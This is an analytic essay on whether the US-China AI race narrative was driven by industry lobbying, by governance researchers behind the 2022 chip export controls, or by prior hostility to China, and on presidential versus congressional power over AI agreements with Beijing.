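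Defence contractors wanted sales, and two of them pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China: Palantir, which makes data software for armed forces, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI won a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

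Liu puts the warnings and the contracts side by side, which shows that the companies had a motive but not that the warnings won them the contracts. The Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI, and it had been asking for it before most of the sales talk that Liu records. Its innovation unit had worried about Chinese access to the technology since Brown and Singh's 2017 report, and in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper was asking technology companies to work with the military, citing China's ambitions.

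In 2024, lobbyists used the race with China as an argument against AI safety law. California's SB 1047 would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, had written that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win global dominance. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated reason was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them, not that it would help China.

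Their next big campaign, for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, failed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote a trade association leader who called the ban "important in the race against China" and an advertisement that said "we can't let China get the upper hand". They also quote Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, on the need to "outrace" China in innovation, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's senior Democrat, warning that if America fell behind China on AI it would "fall behind everywhere". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the ban from a budget bill. Cruz and Schumer both voted with the majority, although they accepted the race framing that companies had used to argue for the ban.

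The industry has kept spending since then. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two funds of its own and paid for the American Edge Project, which ran television advertisements about protecting America's lead over China.

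### OpenAI's wish list and the Action Plan

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned AI strategy. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply, including in every proposal. It used the threat from China to argue for building data centres faster, using AI more in government and loosening copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the company's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030", and finds the same theme in other replies. Anthropic pointed to Chinese efforts to build powerful AI with civilian and military uses, and Google wrote of a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would decide.

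The date OpenAI used comes from the State Council's 2017 plan, which aimed to lead an industry. Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge of fiction does not apply to that goal. OpenAI went beyond the plan when it described a contest between American "democratic principles" and "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI".

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", in July 2025. Officials opened it with a line about global dominance, then declared that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set world standards and compared the contest to the space race. They promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up permits for AI infrastructure, discourage state regulation and buy more AI for the government, especially for the military. Much of this matches what OpenAI had asked for.

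The company's letter can't have set the direction, though, because the White House had already chosen deregulation when it asked companies for their views. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, and a few days later he told officials to change any policy that might hold back AI development.

Companies may have had more influence through the people Trump appointed. David Sacks, who became the White House's lead adviser on AI, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who took a senior technology post, had been an executive at Scale AI. Companies did not need to lobby these officials into believing the race story, but Jacobs' warning about appointments applies here, because Trump may have picked them for beliefs he already shared.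 Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta also each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as Altman did personally.

### How the story is supposed to do damage

Officials can seldom check claims about Chinese AI programmes themselves, and the companies that build AI seem well placed to know. Rendall and colleagues compare the companies' lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. A company ties the threat to a request, such as a contract or the defeat of a bill. Officials then hear the claim again from commissions and advisers with links to the same industry, and eventually stop asking for evidence. One of Liu's examples is the AI commission that Congress set up in 2018, which she describes as full of industry insiders. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. In 2021 the commission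 recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties with commercial suppliers.

In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, identified the technology industry and the American defence establishment as the most vocal advocates of an AI "arms race". In a later report, the institute calls the race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it wins them patronage from their own government and perhaps from other governments.

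The race story allegedly does damage abroad once Chinese officials hear it. People in Beijing who want limits on AI must persuade colleagues that slowing down is safe, and the Action Plan's opening line gave those colleagues an easy argument against it, as the participant in Shanghai complained to Samm Sacks' meeting. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Arbel and Tokson add that investment meant as defence in one country looks like preparation for attack in the other, which leads to more investment, and that each round then seems to prove the race was real all along. They call this a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise writes that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction".

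The effect on safety is easier to see within the United States. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the military to adopt AI quickly, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. An official who believes this has little reason to offer Beijing a mutual slowdown.

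Direct evidence that the story prevented cooperation is thinner. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke list two setbacks. Governments left Chinese institutions out of an international network of AI safety institutes, and Washington put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List. Both made cooperation harder. But Commerce had used the same list against Huawei and Chinese makers of facial recognition tools in 2019, before many people in Washington were worrying about AGI, so the academy's listing could have come from either the race story or ordinary hawkishness.

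In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign against data centres. Kelly's attack on a politician for talking to Chinese experts is close to the mechanism Ó hÉigeartaigh describes. But the accusation would have made less sense to voters if they had not already distrusted China.

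### Was China racing to AGI?

The strongest evidence for the claim that the race story is fiction comes from Beijing's own plans. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The government wants to spread AI through industry to lift the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking workforce, much as it promoted the internet in a similar 2015 plan. The state planning commission has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that many countries shared. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

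Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most influential advisers in Beijing doubt that AGI is close and think today's methods are promising but probably insufficient. Some leading Chinese scientists expect AGI to need a body that can act in the physical world, while most American laboratories expect to reach it mainly by training larger models on more compute. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's compute, which a state project to build AGI on the American model would require. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet keeps AI as secret as governments kept nuclear weapons.

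Rendall and colleagues judge only what China says and does in public, and published plans would not reveal a secret programme. But a project big enough to match the American laboratories would probably need more advanced chips than Beijing could obtain in secret.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive calling it the company's primary objective. Liu replies that these companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. The gap is real, but it reflects what Chinese companies can afford, partly because of American chip controls, and is weak evidence of what they would do with more money. Alibaba is also much richer than Zhipu, so Zhipu's fundraising is a poor guide to what Alibaba can spend.

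The official position shifted slightly in March 2026, when Beijing said in its new Five-Year Plan that it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu reads the wording as cautious and uncommitted, and it falls well short of a national project. But AGI now appears in China's main economic plan, so it is no longer accurate to say that Chinese leaders ignore it. Researchers at CSET had made a similar objection to American commentators, including Schmidt, who by then was criticising American companies for their obsession with AGI. The researchers agreed that China was ahead in putting AI to use across society, but insisted that it had "by no means de-emphasized" AGI.

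In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and, in a criticism of Washington, not "a solo performance by a single country", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new Chinese-backed organisation. These statements fit a strategy of spreading Chinese AI abroad better than a sprint for superintelligence, but they are also a bid for influence.

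American hawks can also answer that China's intentions matter less than Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. A government that wasn't racing to AGI might still get it soon after an American company did, by copying. Arbel and Tokson draw the opposite lesson, that if advances spread this fast, racing ahead mostly helps China advance too. On either reading, the belief that China wanted AGI first mattered less to the case for racing than its promoters claimed.

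### The word "China" already opened doors

Samm Sacks told Liu it was "an open secret in DC" that a proposal gets through once somebody ties it to China. Liu offers the remark as evidence of how lobbyists work, but it's also the best evidence for the rival account, because the tactic works on officials who already fear China. It would have helped companies much less in 2000, when Congress was voting for permanent trade relations with China. Companies took advantage of hawkishness that the trade war, Xinjiang and other disputes had already produced, and Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony looks like an early case.

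Companies also use the slogan to argue for opposite policies, as Anthropic and Nvidia do over chip controls. Trump's advisers have come closer to Nvidia's view that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. They dropped the AGI story but still describe a race, which is hard to explain if the race framing depended on that story. It makes more sense if rivalry with China stayed constant and each group of advisers added its own preferences to it.

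Congressional hearings show the same pattern. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 and finds what it calls AI nationalism, a belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that carries the country's values. Altman tied those values to small businesses that would build on his company's products. Many senators wanted to hear this message, and senators also helped to make the case themselves. One participant contrasted American AI with a Chinese system that must reinforce the Communist Party's values.

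It is also unclear how much the AGI version of the race story had influenced policy when Biden left office. In January 2025 Axios reported that every background conversation with his senior team "came back to China" and that the team's moves on AI aimed to keep Beijing from getting there first. *The Manhattan Trap*, published the same month, says that the AGI race was gaining influence but had "not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy", and that most of Washington only wanted to keep a general technological lead. The officials Axios interviewed were leaving office and had reason to present their record as one grand plan. But they had also run export policy, which the paper's judgement does not cover, so the AGI story may have affected chip controls well before it affected military budgets.

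Hostility alone does not explain everything either. Phenomenal World (2025) describes a consensus that put security ahead of selling key technology to rivals. It says this consensus was breaking down because American technology executives had reached the limits of what they could earn under the controls and wanted foreign markets. The Trump administration then made exporting American AI a priority. In this case, companies moved policy toward selling more abroad and away from the containment that hawks in Congress preferred. If they could do that against the mood in Washington, they may also have had some power to strengthen that mood.

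Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that competition between the two countries is "inevitable for now" and that real obstacles to cooperation exist, but they argue that Americans underestimate how much cooperation is possible because they have misunderstood China's aims. They point to the safety association that Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 with government support, and to Premier Li Qiang's call that July for global solidarity on AI. They do not claim that companies created the rivalry, so Washington's prior hostility to China does not refute this argument. A false belief about AGI could make a hostile government even less willing to talk about AI. Liu also allows that some who tell the race story are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

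The events of 2026 suggest that any such effect was limited. After the row over Sanders, Scott Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard. Within days the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he might lead official AI talks with Beijing. In mid-September Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and by the end of the month he and Xi had agreed to a standing dialogue and an incident channel. Neither Bessent nor Trump had to give up the race framing to negotiate, though nobody knows whether the talks would have begun sooner without it.

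## The case that AI researchers turned existing hostility toward chips

Company lobbying does little to explain the harshest step Washington has taken against Chinese AI. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department ended nearly all sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and restricted sales of the machines that make them. The decision surprised Nvidia, which had more to lose than almost anyone.

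Another account holds that a few AI governance researchers turned Washington's already strong hostility to China toward chips. On this view, officials had no good way to apply that hostility to AI, which is largely software and easy to copy. The researchers pointed out that the software runs on chips, and that a handful of companies in the United States and friendly countries control the supply. Several of the researchers then joined the Biden White House and helped write the export controls on chips.

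### Why compute

The argument for the controls has four steps, and they came from different people.

AI improves predictably as developers put more compute into it. A team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, described this in a 2020 paper on scaling laws, the regular relationship between the resources used to train a model and its performance. That May OpenAI released GPT-3, a far larger language model than its predecessors, which performed much as one would expect from the paper. Ben Buchanan was then a researcher at CSET, the Georgetown centre. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview for ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he treats the paper as probably the strongest technical signal of the period.

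If that is true, the country with the most compute should lead. Buchanan made this case in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020, telling Washington to worry about computing power instead of who had more data.

Compute is also unusually easy to cut off because only a few firms supply the machines essential for making chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, names them. ASML of the Netherlands makes the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon, and Tokyo Electron of Japan and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA of the United States make most of the rest. Blocking only the chips encourages China to make its own, so a government must also block the machines, and then the parts China could use to build them. CSET researchers, including Buchanan, Saif Khan and Tarun Chhabra, co-authored reports urging the United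 States and its allies to expand these controls.

Finally, Washington needed power over foreign companies, and the Trump administration had already found a way to exercise it. Suppliers had evaded the Huawei restrictions by shipping from outside the United States, and the Commerce Department responded with the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control goods made abroad if the maker used American technology. Chris McGuire, who was leading research for the congressional AI commission at the time, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that "the Trump administration demonstrated we had the regulatory tools to cut the Chinese off".

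Scientists and governance researchers therefore gave the reasons for targeting compute, while officials with no special interest in AGI provided the legal means to do it. Trump's officials had also pressed the Dutch to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so they had identified part of China's vulnerability on their own.

### From CSET to the White House

Jason Matheny, who led CSET in its early years, had previously studied threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy supported CSET's founding. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the foundation formally became interested in the risks of advanced AI in 2016 and has since spent more than $530 million on them. Justen works for the Tarbell Center, another of the foundation's grantees.

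The group published its proposals before it had any power to carry them out. In February 2020 Carrick Flynn, who had also worked on AI governance at Oxford, wrote a CSET brief recommending tighter controls on chip technology. Matheny told the House Budget Committee that September that the United States and its allies should jointly control the machines needed to make advanced chips. In March 2021 the AI commission's report recommended export controls, and Khan argued for them before the Senate that month.

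Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject. Their agreement is less impressive because Matheny sat on the commission while running CSET.

By 2021 Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan, Khan and McGuire were all in the Biden administration, at the National Security Council and the White House science office. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he created a new directorate for technology and national security "from whole cloth". Chhabra ran it. Several of the more than two dozen current and former officials who spoke to The Wire China described him as a key architect of the controls, who won over the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments.

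The group first planned controls on chipmaking machines, then added AI chips and the foreign direct product rule. Biden had approved the plan by early 2022. In August Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. On 16 September Sullivan said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. Three weeks later Commerce published more than 100 pages of rules.

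The account so far is documented in public reports and testimony, appointment records, and the participants' own descriptions of their part in the drafting. Matheny's role is the least clear. In ChinaTalk's interview, Buchanan names Chhabra, McGuire, Khan and Teddy Collins as members of the small group that arrived convinced of compute's importance. Matheny appears later in the interview, asking whether the government could find ten more technologies like chips. He was probably involved, given his rank in the science office, and Transformer cites a WIRED report that links him to the work, but neither his rank nor the report establishes what he did.

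The claim that Open Philanthropy influenced the chip controls is an inference. The foundation's grant to CSET shows that it valued the centre's work, but not that it wanted the controls. Matheny's past at Oxford doesn't show that he favoured them because he feared human extinction, since many people who had never considered that risk also wanted them.

CSET employed some of those people. Kevin Wolf had run export controls at the Commerce Department under Obama before he became a fellow there in February 2022. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) called the strategy behind the new rules unprecedented and, despite some flaws, right in scope, scale and timing. Wolf's approval is more telling because, as a lawyer, he also represented many of the firms that the rules hit.

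### What officials said the controls were for

In the rules, Commerce gave mostly military reasons. It said China was using supercomputers to improve the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to study battlefield effects, and it also cited surveillance. But the rules reached well beyond weapons makers. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reports that a clause restricting what American citizens and green-card holders could do for China's chip industry forced firms to suspend some of their work there at once.

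Buchanan defends the public case for the controls, saying they were a sensible policy "independent of AGI considerations" because the same chips help with nuclear weapons and codebreaking. Chhabra, however, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that a big focus in 2022 was where language models were heading, and that weapons modelling was the easiest use for people to understand. He adds that weapons designers do use such chips, but not in numbers that export controls would much affect.

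That admission means the reason the public heard most about could not justify the size of the policy. Sullivan supports him in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), saying that even before ChatGPT his team was convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that compute was central to leading in AI.

The AI boom has given all three men a reason to remember themselves as far-sighted. Chhabra also works for Anthropic, which campaigns for strict controls. But Buchanan published his article on computing power more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and Sullivan gave his speech about keeping the largest possible lead two months before it did, so they did not invent their interest afterwards.

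Evidence that they feared AGI is thinner. Someone who believes that AI will matter to armies and spies has enough reason to want an advantage in chips, without thinking that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, Buchanan said that the administration had been building a foundation for something that would arrive after it left office. He was speaking in hindsight, and Transformer says the administration's concern with AGI grew after the release of ChatGPT, which came after the controls.

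Other officials and analysts saw broader aims. Palmer (2023), in *'An Act of War'*, quotes Emily Kilcrease, a former American trade official, saying that the areas in which Washington did not want China to advance "happen to be the areas that will power future economic growth". A government could want to hold China back in those areas without being influenced by AI research.

The Cold War also influenced how large a lead Washington sought. The AI commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations of chips ahead, and Sullivan went further when he spoke of "as large of a lead as possible". Chhabra defends the change by pointing to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. He says nobody then thought of allowing Moscow technology two generations old, and that the habit of allowing older technology began after the Soviet Union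 had collapsed and America had no great enemy. His argument depends on seeing China as an enemy and would apply to almost any military technology.

Still, the researchers did more than carry out orders from hawks above them. Buchanan says he always wanted the most aggressive version. Sullivan had to weigh retaliation, allies and the interests of American companies, and settled on what he called a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight limits on a few technologies while ordinary chips stayed on sale.

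### Triolo's argument about misuse

Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that the US approach to AI took a wrong turn, which he traces to compute governance, the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware. He finds early versions of the idea in papers on openness in AI by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and in a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark (Clark later co-founded Anthropic). The aim then was to stop anyone from using AI dangerously, and a rule about chips could in principle apply to a reckless American laboratory as well as to a terrorist group.

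Triolo argues that between 2021 and 2022 the target narrowed to China, seen as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI or use AGI to gain a lasting advantage. He says former CSET staff in the White House and Commerce heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking, and complains that they never consulted widely among people who understood China or the chip industry. He writes that China's leading AI companies are civilian, so the military case against them was weak, and that cutting them off made it impossible to agree on global safety rules.

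His dates fit some people better than others. CSET's researchers had China in mind from early on, since Buchanan's 2020 article was about competition between countries and the centre's reports that year already urged controls. In Senate testimony in March 2021, Khan asked the government both to look for ways to work with China that would build confidence and avoid "races to the bottom", and to keep American technology from states that abuse human rights. For the governance researchers, then, concern about China accompanied concern about AI in general rather than replacing it.

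Amodei's views changed more. In 2017 he warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Triolo, who considers those dangers much more pressing now than in 2017, points out that eight years later Amodei firmly advocated winning the race.

Triolo's claim that the controls ruled out global safety rules is too strong. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI nineteen months after the controls came into force, and Sullivan says his policy always reserved space for cooperation. But the controls probably made the higher levels of agreement harder. Verifying limits on AI would involve each side counting or inspecting the other's chips, and Beijing has little reason to open its data centres to a government that is trying to keep chips out of them.

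### Aschenbrenner and Amodei on the American lead

The best-known arguments for an American lead came in 2024, too late to have caused the chip controls, but they gave officials new reasons to keep them. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend on the order of a trillion dollars on compute and energy to reach AGI first.

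Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* sets out a more developed plan. He credited it to a draft from RAND, which Matheny went on to lead. Democracies would form an "entente", scale up AI quickly, deny their rivals advanced chips and turn their lead into military superiority. They would then offer everyone else a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting democratic terms, and those who refused would face a stronger opponent.

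Transformer treats the plan as part of the race story, but it is also a theory of how to reach agreements. On that theory, a government that expects to be much stronger in a few years should put off any serious bargain with Beijing until then, when it can get better terms. A government could reach this conclusion without hostility if it were confident in its lead. This is the clearest way researchers' ideas could hinder verified limits even in a friendlier Washington.

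The plan depends on China not acting before it is outmatched. Triolo thinks that is naive, because a government that believes its rival is close to AGI might attack data centres, or move against Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips American companies use. Neither he nor Amodei can point to a precedent close enough to settle the question.

It is also hard to say what evidence would count against the policy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025, critics said the controls had failed, while Amodei said DeepSeek showed how much they were needed. Clark argued in May 2025 that the company might come closer to its American rivals if it had unlimited compute. Chhabra asks where China would be today without the controls, which is the right question, but nobody can observe the answer. He concedes that China will almost certainly learn to make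 the chips itself, and Buchanan says the lead only gains the United States time. Both men's case therefore depends on the next few years being unusually important. Chhabra says that Anthropic expects transformative AI within about three years, and that Washington should prepare even if the odds are only 60 or 70 percent.

Some members of the AI safety community think the community is partly to blame for the race. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Justen calls Open Philanthropy the movement's most influential institution. When effective altruists discussed the 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI, one wrote that the movement was at least somewhat responsible, because a large share of its policy specialists would have supported something like it or barely resisted it. The same writer put a 50% chance on a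 rumour that leading policy people close to Open Philanthropy broadly shared Aschenbrenner's view of China, and asked Matheny and others to say where they stood.

Another participant remembered the opposite, saying that CSET under Matheny had published research showing that China was further behind in AI than Washington believed, partly to calm fears that were driving a race. That participant accepted that the centre's work on export controls was harder to classify.

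The writers acknowledge that this is hearsay. The most useful remark in the exchange is that people became more hawkish after spending time in Washington, where it is damaging to say both that AI will be very powerful and that there is no urgent need to beat China. If so, hawkishness in Washington caused some of the race framing among researchers, and the critics who treat that framing as an independent cause have counted the same force twice.

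### Would the controls have come anyway?

Some controls were probably coming anyway. By the end of Trump's first term, Commerce had blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Sullivan credits that administration with having "pioneered" restrictions at choke points, which his team then took forward. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, told the Carnegie Endowment that the pivot to competition began in the first Trump administration. Sullivan himself had declared the era of engagement over in a 2019 article with Kurt Campbell.

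The political mood in 2022 also helped. According to four people who knew of his instructions, Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China, though he asked them to keep the chip controls narrow. Work on the rules was already well advanced when China held military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but a former official told The Wire China that the exercises created an "enabling environment". Republicans in Congress welcomed the controls and asked for more.

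The same reporting contains evidence against the idea that researchers persuaded reluctant officials. As early as the transition, people who would join the administration had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking machines, so whoever gave those instructions already wanted the policy. But Buchanan remembers that few people in government cared about AI in 2021, when the pandemic and Afghanistan took up everyone's time, and that Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope".

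The two recollections may describe different parts of the policy. The instructions concerned machines, where Trump's officials had already taken the first steps. The ban on AI chips was newer, because it covered a whole country, whereas Trump's measures had named particular companies. Doug O'Laughlin, president of the consultancy SemiAnalysis, said one of the biggest surprises was that Washington would not sell AI chips to China at all.

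The Commerce Department seems unlikely to have produced the ban unprompted. When officials revised the rules in 2023, the department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. The White House refused, but so did the three other departments involved, which suggests that by then the hard line had support well beyond the former researchers.

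Without the group from CSET and the commission, Washington would probably still have restricted chipmaking machines and added more Chinese companies to its lists, but it probably wouldn't have banned exports of advanced AI chips to all of China in October 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and with the attention that followed, somebody would very likely have proposed a ban. The group may therefore have brought the ban forward by a year or two and made it stricter. Even that would have mattered, because Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100 and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could stock up.

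Papers that are still inside the government could test this estimate.

- Any draft from Trump's last year in office that would have barred AI chips to all of China would show that the idea did not need the researchers.
- The instructions given during the transition would show who wanted controls on machines, and whether AI was the reason.
- The memo on which Biden decided would show how much weight his advisers gave to weapons, to AI in general and to AGI, and what he would have chosen if he had turned the AI chip ban down.
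- Minutes of meetings between departments would show whether the Pentagon or the Energy Department had asked for limits on AI chips before the White House did.

Sullivan also ran an exercise in the White House Situation Room in 2022, in which officials from several agencies played out an AI arms race with China. According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, the possible outcomes included trade wars, real wars and the arrival of AGI. If the exercise came before October, the most speculative part of the researchers' thinking had reached senior officials while they were still working on the controls. The details and results are classified.

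## The case that presidents can reach agreements despite Congress

The White House restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and opened talks with Beijing on AI, both without a vote in Congress. Tarun Chhabra, a key architect of the chip controls, co-led the American delegation when the two sides met in Geneva in May 2024.

Episodes like this support the case that a president who wants an agreement with Beijing can usually find a form that Congress has no power to stop. Hostile members can retaliate by cutting budgets, delaying appointments and adding conditions to other laws, but they can seldom forbid the deal. If that is right, hawkishness in Congress was not enough by itself to prevent official talks, an incident channel or a statement of principle, and the choices of presidents and of Beijing explain why there were so few of them before 2025.

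The argument is weaker for verified limits on AI, because they would have to bind American companies, and only Congress can pass the laws to do that.

### Four legal forms

Congress has more power over treaties than over other kinds of agreement. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can block one even if the president and most of the Senate support it. The Senate last approved a nuclear arms treaty in December 2010, when it voted 71 to 26 for New START, which limited American and Russian warheads. An AI treaty with China would need about as many votes, and the Senate has since passed its Hong Kong and Xinjiang laws without objection.

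A president can instead ask both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary law, as presidents usually do with trade deals. Nixon did this in 1972 with the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. He had little choice, because the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars an administration from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments without a treaty or a new law. Autonomous weapons are surely armaments, though chatbots probably are not, so a binding limit on military AI would probably have to go to Congress.

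An executive agreement binds the United States under international law, but the president makes it on his own authority or under powers that Congress has already given him. One example is the science agreement that Washington and Beijing signed in January 1979, which the Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) describes. It obliges both governments to encourage contacts between their agencies and universities, and it names the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) as the American agent. It originally ran for five years, and the two governments repeatedly extended it by protocol. OSTP's director signed the 2011 extension for the United States.

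Congress has the least influence over political commitments. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report the more important ones and all executive agreements to Congress, but only after the government has made them.

An agreement is easier to reach without Congress, but the next president can also abandon it without Congress. Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the same point on the day Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. He said that nothing Xi told Biden was "binding on the next two presidents", which was why he wanted laws (Washington Times, 2023).

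### How Congress raises the price

Congress can forbid agencies to spend money on carrying out an agreement. The spending law for fiscal year 2026, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), bars any spending to implement the Arms Trade Treaty, which the United States signed in 2013, until the Senate approves it. Congress could easily add a similar provision for an AI treaty.

Congress can also make the president submit a deal and wait while lawmakers review it. A 2015 law, which the Senate passed 98 to 1, required Obama to send the Iran deal to Congress and leave sanctions in place during the review. Republicans controlled both houses and opposed the deal, but its opponents in the Senate got only 58 of the 60 votes they needed to force a vote on rejecting it. If Congress had voted to reject the deal, Obama could have vetoed the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each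 house.

Congressional review does more damage when a deal can't operate until the president certifies that the other country has met certain conditions. The Reagan administration signed an agreement on civil nuclear trade with China in July 1985. Congress attached conditions, then added more after the Tiananmen killings, and no president certified that China had met them until Clinton did in January 1998.

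Members of Congress now want the power to review chip exports to China. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain exports to China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Congress could then block the licence by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. The bill doesn't mention talks, but it would make it harder for a president to give Beijing better chips in return for limits on AI.

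A single senator can delay a nominee because the Senate does most of its business by unanimous consent. In 2021 Marco Rubio, then a senator, held up Nicholas Burns, Biden's choice for ambassador to Beijing. Rubio relented that December in a deal that also brought a vote on the bill against goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang, and the Senate confirmed Burns by 75 to 18. The delay lasted months but did not change the administration's policy on talking to China.

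Hearings cost officials time and can damage their reputations, and officials sometimes fear them more than a vote they expect to win.

On AI, Congress's greatest power may be to withhold legislation. A cap on how large a model each country may train would have to bind Google, OpenAI and their rivals, and Washington has few powers to enforce one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes federal authority to monitor, evaluate or hold back the most advanced models as basically non-existent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit with the most experience of testing such models, works with companies only through voluntary arrangements. The export rules that Commerce used against Anthropic in June 2026 govern who may use a model, so they are a poor basis for limiting what a company may train at home. A president could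 promise Beijing a cap and then lack a clear law for enforcing it, even if Congress were friendly to China.

### The Wolf Amendment

The Wolf Amendment is the closest Congress has come to forbidding dealings with Beijing outright. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican, chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA and OSTP. In April 2011 he added a clause to the spending law that barred both from using their money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" unless a later law authorised it.

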